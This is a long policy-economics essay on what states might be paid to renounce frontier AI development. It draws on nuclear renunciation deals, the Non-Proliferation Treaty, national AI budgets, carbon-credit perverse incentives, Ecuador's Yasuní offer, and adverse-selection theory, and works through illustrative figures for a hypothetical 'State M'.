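In November 2026, after a war with the United States and Israel, mediators from Qatar and Pakistan were trying to revive the same cap on enrichment. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) reports terms that the Saudi channel Al Arabiya attributed to anonymous sources. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67% on its own soil, but would dilute its 60% uranium and readmit inspectors. In return, it would get back $6–9 billion of frozen funds, and the United States would end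 its naval blockade as the Strait of Hormuz reopened.

Adjusted for inflation, the cash is only about a tenth of what Iran could use in 2015, even though its uranium is now much closer to weapons grade. The comparison leaves out sanctions, on which the reported terms are vague. The end of the blockade may be worth more to Iran than the money, and Washington can offer that only because it imposed the blockade.

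The US-Iran talks had stalled by 21 November, according to ETV Bharat's Urdu report *یورینیم تنازع پر امریکہ ایران مذاکرات تعطل کا شکار* (2026). The US wanted written guarantees that Iran would get rid of its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said the uranium couldn't leave the country, as The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026) also reports.

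Araqchi asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later and the war resumed. By his account, fighting had restarted fifteen days after a ceasefire in June. An American president has already abandoned a deal that Iran was complying with, so a new American promise is worth less to Iran than the same promise was in 2015. Iran should therefore want more of the payment up front. The United States doubts Iran's promises too, so it would rather pay more of it later.

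### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself a purchase?

Most countries that renounced nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without negotiating individual compensation. The treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

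Stafford and Trager treat civilian nuclear technology as a real incentive for states to forgo nuclear weapons, and call the exchange a fundamental bargain. They note that only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build such weapons have done so, and think civilian help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them. They accept that other factors also mattered, including protection by nuclear-armed allies.

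In *The United States and the Role of Nuclear Co-operation and Assistance in the Design of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2014), the historian Dane Swango argues that the American officials who designed the treaty did not intend nuclear assistance as compensation for other countries' restraint.

Ukraine is a weak example for Stafford and Trager. In Pifer's account, it wanted security assurances, compensation for the value of its uranium, help with the cost of dismantling, and acceptable conditions for carrying it out. Russia did supply reactor fuel, which is civilian technology, but as payment for the material it received.

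The size and distribution of the benefits also support Swango's view. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks its members for roughly €100 million a year for technical cooperation, spread over about 150 countries, or less than €1 million each. Countries could also get such benefits without signing the treaty. Pakistan has received this help without ever joining, and India got reactors and fuel from abroad before and after it tested a bomb. But even a small benefit may have been enough to persuade a country that didn't want a bomb to sign.

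Civilian help can also make weapons easier to build. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) reported a similar link between weapons programmes and the International Atomic Energy Agency's help with the nuclear fuel cycle.

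Nicholas Miller objects in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the danger is overstated, because a civilian programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both sides could be right about different kinds of help. A country that depends on imported fuel has a reason not to seek weapons, since the supplier can cut it off, but a plant that separates plutonium would help it make a bomb. Anyone offering AI as compensation has a similar choice between giving access to a model they host and supplying the chips and methods to train one.

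### What the prices leave out

The first table shows only what states settled for under pressure, in deals that were actually made, so a negotiator can't conclude from it that renunciation is cheap.

Threats directly lower the price a state will accept. If refusing to sign would lead to sanctions costing State M $50 billion, it would give up its $68 billion right to build for only $18 billion (illustrative figures). South Korea is an extreme case. Its president, Park Chung-hee, had begun a weapons programme because he doubted American protection, and the United States stopped the programme by threatening to withdraw more of that protection. The recorded price was zero, although Park evidently valued what he gave up.

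Inherited weapons were cheap to buy out for a different reason. Ukraine and Kazakhstan hadn't paid to build them, couldn't readily use them and would have had to spend heavily to keep them. Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed more quickly than Ukraine to give theirs up, and the 1994 statement promised both countries compensation for their uranium too.

Pakistan turned down two American offers. In 1976, Henry Kissinger offered it about a hundred attack aircraft if it gave up plans for a plutonium plant. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Clinton tried to dissuade Pakistan from carrying out its own, but Pakistan tested anyway. Nawaz Sharif, then prime minister, has said Clinton's offer was worth $5 billion, or about 8% of Pakistan's GDP, which is roughly twice the share that Ukraine accepted. Sharif had reason to exaggerate the sacrifice, but even half that sum would be about the same share of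 GDP as Ukraine accepted, so Ukraine's price may not be typical.

These refusals can greatly distort the record, because the states whose weapons mattered most to them, such as Israel, never appear among the sales. Suppose ten states have reservation prices of $1 billion, $2 billion and so on up to $10 billion, and no payer will go above $4 billion. Four states sell at their reservation prices, for an average of $2.5 billion, while the average reservation price for all ten is $5.5 billion.

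States with very low prices are also missing from the record. Sweden and Switzerland explored nuclear weapons and dropped the idea without being paid to. Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that since the 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred dependent countries from starting programmes. If so, the visible cases are mostly countries that were hard to deter. Adding the missing low prices would pull the average down, so the direction of the overall bias isn't clear. But among countries that already have a serious programme and a serious enemy, the recorded prices are almost certainly too low.

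### From warheads to models

If State M were paid the same share of its GDP as Ukraine was, it would receive $30–45 billion. The reactors promised to North Korea, scaled the same way, would come to about $220 billion. Neither figure is a good starting point for an offer, because the value of State M's right to build depends on its chance of reaching the frontier. If State M is certain to reach it, the right is worth $68 billion and the Ukrainian rate is too low. If its chance is one in four, the right is worth $8 billion and the Ukrainian rate is several times too high.

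The prices don't transfer to AI, partly because a nuclear weapon earns no money. Giving one up saves the cost of guarding and maintaining it, and the uranium can be sold. A successful AI developer has customers, so a state that closes it loses income every year. A laggard's developer may be losing money, in which case closing it would save State M's treasury something, as disarming did for Ukraine's. A payer could at least buy the chips at market value, much as Russia paid for the uranium, but the state would still want compensation for giving up the right to build.

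Private ownership makes an AI deal harder to carry out. Ukraine's government could put its warheads on a train, but State M's government would have to close a company it doesn't own. It could face claims from shareholders, and the engineers could leave for a foreign competitor. A country that ships a warhead away no longer has it, but a model can be copied, so the government would also have to make sure that nobody had kept a copy.

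In 1994, everyone also knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Ukrainian officials could ask what it would cost to keep theirs and whether the weapons would deter Russia, and get useful answers within a day. Nobody has AGI, so State M's officials can't ask their engineers what it does or look up what its parts would sell for. A fixed price that seems generous at signing could look far too low ten years later, and the next government would then have a strong reason to leave the agreement.

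The way these states were paid is a better guide for AI than the amounts they received. State M could hand over chips in batches and receive money or access at the same time, much as warheads were exchanged for reactor fuel. It should avoid a deal like North Korea's, in which the main benefit arrives years later and depends on a foreign legislature voting for money every year. If it wants protection in return for renouncing, it should ask for troops, equipment or a treaty that its ally's parliament has ratified, rather than a promise of consultations like the one Ukraine got.

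## What do national AI budgets reveal about the value states place on their own capability?

No state has sold its right to build frontier AI, but many are spending public money on AI of their own. Economists can infer what something is worth to a buyer from what the buyer chooses to pay, an approach called *revealed preference* that goes back to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. If a shopper freely pays $5 for a sandwich, it is worth at least $5 to her, though she might have been willing to pay $12.

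The same reasoning applies to a government only under certain conditions:

- The government has to spend the money, since an announcement costs almost nothing.
- It has to give up something else it wants. A ministry that must use up its budget by March reveals very little.
- The people who decide have to care about the cost. Ministers spend taxpayers' money and may value a photograph beside a supercomputer more than taxpayers do.
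- They need a rough idea of what they are buying.
- The spending has to be for AI capability. If half the benefit of a chip factory is jobs in a marginal constituency, the floor under the value of AI is much lower than the factory's cost.

A state's reservation price for renouncing its own AI can be lower than even a reliable floor on the value it places on that AI. Suppose State M plans to spend $2 billion on a national model that it values at $2.5 billion. If it renounces the model before spending anything, it keeps the $2 billion and loses only $0.5 billion. (All State M figures are illustrative.) The budget also shows only what State M will pay to have its own AI instead of buying access, not what AI as a whole is worth to it.

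### What ten governments have promised

The table gives public commitments, with multi-year sums spread evenly over their terms and GDP figures rounded. Almost all the commitments are announced or proposed amounts rather than actual spending.

| State | Public money | Mainly for | Share of GDP a year | Private money announced alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £2 billion by 2030 (2025), £500 million for AI companies (2026) | Research computing, start-ups | 0.02% | £44 billion for data centres |
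| European Union institutions | About €1 billion a year | Research, adoption | 0.006% | €150 billion pledged by companies and investors (2025) |
| France | €2.5 billion under the France 2030 plan (2021) | Research, training, adoption | 0.02% | €109 billion, much of it foreign (2025) |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030 (2024), partly loans and guarantees | Chips | 0.2% | |
| South Korea | 21.3 trillion won for 2027 (2026) | AI, chips, data centres | 0.8% | 800 trillion won for chip plants |
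| South Korea | 4.7 trillion won for 2027 (2026) | A frontier model | 0.17% | Companies must match the state's money |
| India | ₹104 billion over five years (2024) | Computing, start-ups, models | 0.006% | |
| Canada | C$2.4 billion over about five years (2024) | Computing | 0.02% | |
| Saudi Arabia | Capital for Humain, a state-owned AI company (2025), no total given | Data centres, Arabic models | Unknown | |
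| United Arab Emirates | 13 billion dirhams from Abu Dhabi for 2025–27 (2025) | AI in government | 0.2% | |
| China | 60 billion yuan national AI fund (2025) | AI companies | 0.01% if spent over five years | |

The Chinese figure surely far understates state support, because local governments and state banks also fund AI. Mint cites a Reuters report that one developer, Zhipu AI, has received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed funding. Abu Dhabi announced 13 billion dirhams for its strategy, or about $3.5 billion, not the $13 billion that Mint reports.

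India shows how far spending can fall short of an announcement. Its government budgeted about ₹5.5 billion for the first year of the IndiaAI Mission, the programme in the table, and later cut the estimate to ₹1.7 billion. A floor based on the announced sum would have been about three times too high for that year.

South Korea's two rows can't simply be added. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) describes the 4.7 trillion won as separate from the larger sum. But *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (Money Today, 2026) puts the science ministry's AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, or 57% of the government's AI total. That implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won, which must overlap with at least part of the other figures. All these figures are proposals, and the AI items may have changed before the budget passed. *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living*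 (Oh, 2026) reports that the National Assembly cut 6.2 trillion won and added 10.3 trillion before passing it on 2 December. The GDP shares assume an economy of about 2,760 trillion won, based on a China Daily (2025) report that defence spending of 66.3 trillion won would be 2.4% of GDP.

Korea's 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, is the clearest commitment to frontier development in the table. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest would pay for training data. The state would take equity in the project, so it might recover some of the money by selling its shares. To justify the spending, the project's other benefits need only be worth what the government expects to lose on those shares, which could be well below 4.7 trillion won.

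Japan's economy ministry also set aside about ¥387 billion for fiscal 2026, but that covers data and robotics as well as domestic models. Most of the other governments are paying for researchers' computing time, start-ups, or the use of AI in public services, and would still want much of that if they renounced frontier AI.

### Smaller than Apollo, and much smaller than OpenAI

Converted to dollars, the public commitments in the table come to roughly $31 billion a year, or $35 billion if none of South Korea's frontier project is already included. OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. South Korea and Japan account for about four-fifths of the $31 billion, and much of their money is for chip factories and data centres.

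South Korea's frontier project would have about $7 billion once companies match the state's contribution. That is a seventh of OpenAI's computing bill. Even if each of the 10,000 new chips did the work of ten H100s, the project would have about 6% of the capacity OpenAI was using in December 2025.

The budgets look less modest as a share of the economy. According to Deborah Stine's 2009 comparison for the Congressional Research Service, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive years. South Korea's frontier project would take 0.17%, a little under half that share, while the British, French and Canadian commitments are about a twentieth of it.

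A middle-sized country could match Apollo's share of GDP and still have little chance of reaching the frontier. For State M, 0.4% of GDP is $4 billion a year, so it would need fifteen years to raise the $60 billion for one attempt. Raising it in four years would take 1.5% of GDP a year, nearly four times Apollo's peak. Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost $500 billion over four years. That is 6% of South Korea's GDP a year, more than twice what the country plans to spend on defence.

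The comparison is also slightly unfair to today's governments. The United States had to develop the atomic bomb in 1943 and a way to reach the moon in 1961 because it couldn't get either from anyone else. Today's governments can rent AI and are paying only for the ownership premium, so we should expect them to pay less.

### Does a small budget mean a low value?

Most governments may not think owning frontier AI is worth much, or they may think it would be worth a fortune but that they have almost no chance of getting it.

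Consider two possible governments of State M, each willing to spend up to $2 billion on a national model and not a dollar more:

| Government | Value of success | Chance of success | Most it would spend | Price of permanent renunciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimpressed | $10 billion | 0.2 | $2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Pessimistic | $400 billion | 0.005 | $2 billion | $19.8 billion |

An outsider who sees only the $2 billion budget can't tell which government State M has. If the governments' chances of success never changed, the difference wouldn't matter, because an attempt that costs $2 billion and returns $2 billion on average has no net value to either.

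The last column is based on a one-in-ten chance that cheaper methods will raise the chance of success to 0.5, with the cost still at $2 billion. The unimpressed government would then gain 0.5 × 10 − 2, or $3 billion, from an attempt, and the pessimistic one would gain $198 billion. A government that renounces permanently gives up, on average, a tenth of its sum, so the pessimistic government would want 66 times as much to sign the same renunciation.

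A government may also spend nothing because it is waiting, like State M, which had a $68 billion option and a frontier budget of zero.

Government statements don't settle how much states value their own AI capability either. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) says AI capabilities "will determine the global balance of power in the 21st Century", but Britain's public commitments come to about 0.02% of GDP a year. Either ministers don't quite believe this, or they don't think more money would buy Britain much of that power. The rest of the plan fits the second explanation better, because ministers say they won't try to replicate every part of the supply chain and want "strategic leverage" in a few areas where British companies are strong.

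South Korea's choice of target also suggests doubts about its chances. President Lee Jae Myung told parliament that the national model should achieve world-leading performance and called it a "national strategic asset", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. But Nam reports that the project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. A government that cared only about performance would download one of those. South Korea seems willing to pay billions of dollars to own a model, or for the skills its engineers would gain by building one.

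A payer could learn more by raising the apparent odds of a coalition than by reading the budget. If State M believed that a well-funded coalition was about to form, a pessimistic government would rush to join, while an unimpressed one would probably decline. But this would be an expensive test, because the coalition might then form.

### What inflates the totals

Governments often announce the same money more than once. In 2025 the UK government promised up to £2 billion for public computing, including over £1 billion for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers, and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers had already announced the Edinburgh machine a few weeks earlier (EPCC, *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer*, 2025). The June 2026 hardware plan included a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, and Blackman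 (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, places that machine in Edinburgh too.

The 2025 plan listed Edinburgh and the Research Resource separately, so these may well be two machines with the same price. But the new one could still be part of the £1 billion promised earlier. The hardware plan's £400 million for specialised chips falls within the £750 million, so it isn't extra, and £100 million of it had already been announced. Britain's commitments come to about £720 million a year if everything in the hardware plan is new, or about £570 million if the supercomputer isn't. Either total is about 0.02% of GDP, so any double counting has little effect on the conclusion.

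Private money distorts the totals much more. The hardware plan's £1.1 billion is "public and private investment", although The Star's *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) calls it Britain's commitment. In France, foreign investors supplied much of the €109 billion that President Macron announced in February 2025, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Foreign funds invest in French data centres for the returns they expect, so their spending doesn't show what the French government would pay to own a frontier model. The same data centres could also run American models.

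Companies can also push up public spending. In June, South Korea's presidential office announced three "megaprojects" in chips, AI data centres and AI for machines such as robots, costing a total of 1,558 trillion won. The chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group joined the president for the briefing. Their companies would benefit from the budget that followed, though their presence doesn't prove that they lobbied for it. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) gives slow economic growth as the government's main reason for the spending. Much of the 21.3 trillion won may therefore reflect the value South Korea places on its chip industry.

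A government that hopes to be paid to give up frontier AI has another reason to announce a large programme, whether or not it intends to finish it.

### Did budgets rise after the Fable suspension?

Most of the commitments in the table predate the suspension of June 2026, so they can't show how much governments now value protection from a cut-off. Britain, for example, published its hardware plan on 8 June, four days before the suspension order.

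The immediate reaction was mostly talk. Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called access to AI capabilities essential, but it mentions no new money. At the end of August, ministers opened a £100 million competition, but it is for start-ups that improve public services and has little to do with replacing Claude. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes it as the latest part of Sovereign AI, an existing £500 million programme.

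After the suspension, participants in India's debate proposed a fund of $5 billion a year, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That would be about twenty times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget, but the government hadn't committed to the fund.

South Korea is the best candidate for a real response to the order, since it proposed its frontier project within four months, but its wider AI budget was already rising fast. In November 2025, Lee proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, more than three times the 2025 figure, according to eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending, boost defence budget*. That was an increase of about 7 trillion won. If the 2027 total is 16.5 trillion, the increase after the suspension is about 6 trillion. The definitions may have changed, but these figures show no acceleration.

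South Korea also had more money to spend. The Business Times' *South Korea’s Lee vows to make bold AI investment* reports that extra tax revenue from the chip boom will largely finance a new 162.3 trillion won fund, and that the government expects its deficit to shrink from 3.9% of GDP to 0.1%. We therefore can't conclude from South Korea's higher AI spending alone that it has come to value AI capability more.

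The suspension may have changed what South Korea buys more than how much it spends. Nam reports that the existing national model programme will continue but shift towards industry-specific uses, while the new project will pursue a frontier model. We would expect a government that had become more worried about access to add a frontier model, but we would expect the same of a government with a windfall and a new generation of chips to buy. Countries without a chip boom would provide a better test, and their 2027 and 2028 budgets will be the first that ministries could prepare from the start with the suspension in mind.

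## Do states exaggerate their AI ambitions to be paid more?

Outsiders can't tell from a budget how much a government wants frontier AI. If somebody offers to pay for restraint, a government with little interest in the technology can gain by exaggerating its interest.

Suppose a payer faces a state that is equally likely to be serious or unserious about frontier AI. (All the AI payments in this section are illustrative.)

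| Type of state | Least it would accept | What its restraint is worth to the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Unserious | $5 billion | $5 billion |

If the payer could recognise a serious state, any price between $40 billion and $60 billion would benefit both sides. But an unserious state would also claim to be serious, because at $40 billion it would get $35 billion more than it needs.

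If the payer offers $40 billion, either type of state will accept. The restraint is worth $32.5 billion to the payer on average, so the payer loses $7.5 billion. If it offers $5 billion, only an unserious state accepts and the payer gains nothing. The payer therefore gains from offering $40 billion only if it is at least 64% sure that the state is serious. If it is less sure, a serious state goes unpaid, even though a deal would have helped both sides.

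### Used cars and secret prices

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only what an average car is worth. The owners of good cars then keep them, so most of the cars on sale are bad. A serious state is like the owner of a good car, because it needs $40 billion to renounce frontier AI but would be offered only $32.5 billion, the value of the average restraint.

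No way of negotiating can solve this if the payer can offer only money and can't check what the state says. To keep an unserious state honest, the payer would have to give it the $35 billion it could gain by lying. Half of all states are unserious, so these payments average $17.5 billion per state, while the deals with serious states create a gain of only $10 billion when averaged over all states. Someone else, perhaps an ally, would have to supply the remaining $7.5 billion.

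*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves a related result for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can complete every trade that would benefit both sides unless an outsider subsidises it. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that both sides need a reward for being honest, and the gains from trade don't cover both rewards.

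Their proof assumes that the valuations are independent and spread continuously over a range, so it doesn't cover the two-type example above. The deal in that example fails because what the payer gets depends on something only the state knows, which is the problem Akerlof described.

In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, each side's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. If that range is zero to $60 billion, even the best procedure produces a deal only when the payer's limit is at least $15 billion above the state's price. That rules out 44% of the deals that would help both sides, though they are the least valuable ones and account for only 16% of the possible gains. Completing those deals too would take a $10 billion subsidy.

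One procedure that does this well is for both sides to name a price and split the difference. The states that care least about frontier AI exaggerate most under this procedure. A state that would renounce it for nothing asks for $15 billion, one that would accept $15 billion asks for $25 billion, and one that needs $45 billion asks for exactly that.

### Bluffing, and building something to sell

A state can bluff about plans it doesn't intend to carry out, or it can start a real programme in the hope of being paid to stop. Either can cost the payer money, but a real programme also creates a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist and that remains if no deal is reached.

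States have often used the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme to bargain. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, cites a 1975 American intelligence assessment that found Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had all used it to seek military help and firmer defence commitments. Japan had used it to bargain for the return of Okinawa. The assessment predicted more such cases, and Volpe lists six countries that threatened to proliferate over the next four decades: Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

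Some threats were open. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plutonium plant, so the threat wasn't impossible to carry out.

This doesn't prove that these countries were bluffing or built their programmes to sell them. Volpe accepts that countries don't invest in expensive nuclear projects just to collect bargaining chips. Some governments want a bomb and negotiate only when sanctions or technical problems force them to. Others have a nuclear programme for different reasons and discover that it gives them leverage. A former spokesman for Iran's negotiators said that the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work led the country in 2003 to seek the greatest possible concessions in return for cooperation.

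North Korea tested a nuclear bomb twelve years after its 1994 deal, so it clearly wasn't bluffing about its ability. It may have wanted both the concessions and the bomb.

Threatening to proliferate is also an unreliable way to get paid. In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) found that it won concessions for some states but failed for many others.

### The factories that made more waste

Carbon credits provide stronger evidence that people will produce something so they can be paid to destroy it. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon-credit scheme set up by the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries earned 11,700 credits for each ton of HFC-23 they destroyed.

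Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At the peak price, a factory could spend under €11,700 to destroy a ton and earn more than €280,000. The German research institute Öko-Institut had warned in 2005 that the credits could be worth more than it cost to make the refrigerant.

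*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The scheme, which became public in 2003, limited most factories' credits according to their output between 2001 and 2004, so managers had a year or more to raise their output and with it their future credits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) cites evidence that they did. Under a related scheme in Russia, factories increased their waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by producing more.

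The damage may have been smaller than this suggests, because the Clean Development Mechanism's rules also left some real reductions without credits. In the case Munnings and colleagues consider most likely, about 14% of the credits were for reductions that never happened, but an almost equal amount of real reductions received none. Their discussion paper relies heavily on an expert's estimate of how the factories would have grown without the scheme. With other assumptions, the net effect ranges from 147 million extra tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to a cut of 503 million tons.

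A factory can produce more waste gas cheaply, whereas an AI programme costs billions. But a state that expected to be paid $40 billion for renouncing frontier AI could spend up to $35 billion on a programme it didn't want and still profit.

### Ecuador's unsold restraint

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return, he wanted other countries to pay at least $3.6 billion (about $4.25 a barrel), half the revenue Ecuador would lose, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity.

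Ecuador received less than 0.4% of what it asked for. When Correa gave up in August 2013, donors had paid $13 million and pledged another $116 million, according to the campaign group Amazon Watch. The United Nations Development Programme gave Climate Home News lower figures, with $52.2 million committed and $10.2 million of that deposited.

Donors had more reason to doubt that Ecuador would keep its promise not to drill than to suspect it of inventing the oil. Correa had said from the beginning that he would drill if the money didn't arrive. Martin and Scholz describe in *Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT Initiative* how he also prepared to drill while he was collecting contributions. In 2009 Ecuador agreed to let Russian companies explore the neighbouring block, and in March 2010 Correa announced a licensing process for the protected field. Germany, an early supporter, withdrew later that year and put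 its money into forest protection instead.

If Ecuador had ruled out drilling, nobody would have needed to pay, but its preparations to drill made donors fear that it would go ahead even if they paid. Germany's parliament also worried that other oil producers could use the plan as a precedent to make impossible financial demands. When it backed the plan in 2008, it stressed that Ecuador didn't mean to set a general precedent.

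In 2023 Ecuadorians voted by 5.5 million to 3.9 million to stop drilling in the field, so by then a majority was evidently willing to leave the oil alone without the $3.6 billion. That doesn't show that Correa exaggerated in 2007, because his government later opened the field to drilling and public opinion may have changed.

### How a payer could test the claims

A payer could ignore what states say and pay for capability that inspectors can count, such as chips and data centres. Suppose 80% of serious states have a large AI data centre and only 20% of unserious ones do. If the payer offers $40 billion only to states with a data centre, 80% of the eligible states will be serious and the payer will gain $9 billion on average. The payer can therefore gain from an imperfect test, but this one excludes serious states that are waiting to see whether frontier AI is worth building.

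A payment scheme also stops working if states can build a data centre in order to qualify. Munnings and colleagues therefore recommend not announcing a scheme while participants can still change the record it will be based on. For AI, the payer could count only the capability a state had on a past date. Researchers were already discussing benefits in return for restraint by 2025, so the end of 2024 might be a safe cutoff.

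With an old reference date, however, a state that became serious about AI later would have no reason to sign. South Korea proposed its frontier project in 2026, so its project wouldn't count. The carbon scheme had the same problem. It excluded factories that hadn't operated for at least three years of the reference period, so nobody had a reason to build a new factory for the credits, but newer factories also had no reason to stop polluting.

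Another approach is to offer every state in a class the same terms, so that no state gains by haggling. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, note that Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem disappears if an outsider sets the price and the aim is only to complete the trades both sides want at that price. They show that it returns when the sale involves several units or kinds of goods. A treaty should therefore set one price for the whole renunciation instead of separate prices for chips, researchers and models.

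Offering every state the same terms can be expensive. If ten states have reservation prices of $1 billion, $2 billion and so on up to $10 billion, buying them all out at one price costs $100 billion, although their reservation prices total $55 billion. A single price also doesn't work in the original example unless at least 64% of the class is serious, so the payer would first have to sort states by capability.

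The payer could also ask for a signal that costs an unserious state more. Suppose a state must spend $45 billion on data centres for running existing models. A serious state might get $43 billion of use from them, and an unserious one only $5 billion. If the payer then offers $43 billion, the serious state is left with $41 billion after the net cost of the signal, which is enough for it to accept. The unserious state is left with $3 billion, too little to make imitating a serious state worthwhile. But $45 billion is a huge sum for a middle-sized country, and the data centres would make it easier to resume frontier development later.

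It may be better to pay in something only a serious state wants. If a state wants frontier AI because it fears a neighbour, a defence guarantee might be worth $45 billion to it but only $4 billion to an unserious state. If the guarantee costs the payer $50 billion, the payer still gains $10 billion from a serious state, and the unserious state turns it down. This wouldn't work for a state that wants frontier AI mainly for its industry.

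### When a state hides its ambition

A state that expects punishment instead of payment has an incentive to understate its ambitions. Mehta and Whitlark point to research suggesting that countries invite sanctions and preventive strikes by seeking the ability to make nuclear weapons. A government that wants frontier AI could similarly face chip controls or sabotage, so it might describe its programme as computing for universities.

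Threats of sabotage deter serious states from declaring their ambitions more than they deter bluffers. Suppose a state that declares itself serious will either be paid $50 billion to renounce frontier AI or suffer sabotage that destroys its ability to build it. If that ability is worth $40 billion to a serious state, declaring would gain it $10 billion or lose it $40 billion, so it should keep quiet if the chance of sabotage is above 20%. An unserious state that values the ability at $5 billion would gain $45 billion or lose $5 billion, so it should keep bluffing unless the chance is above 90%. A payer that also makes threats may therefore hear mostly from states that don't want frontier AI very much.

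A state can also switch from hiding its work to bargaining over it, as Iran did after its secret nuclear work came to light. A payer that wants honest answers about AI would have to promise not to use them as a reason for sanctions, and the state would have to believe that promise.

### Has any state inflated its AI plans for this reason?

There is no public evidence that a state has exaggerated its AI plans to be paid for dropping them. Governments have had little reason to try, since nobody is known to have offered such a payment.

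Ambition alone doesn't show that a state is bluffing. South Korea's chip boom helps explain its budget, and the Gulf states want to earn money from something other than oil. Slow administration could explain why India spent less than it had announced.

Stronger evidence of exaggeration would be internal documents in which ministers discuss what a programme could be sold for, or a programme that gets funding only when negotiations are near. A payer should give more weight to programmes that governments funded before anyone made a serious offer than to programmes they announced afterwards.
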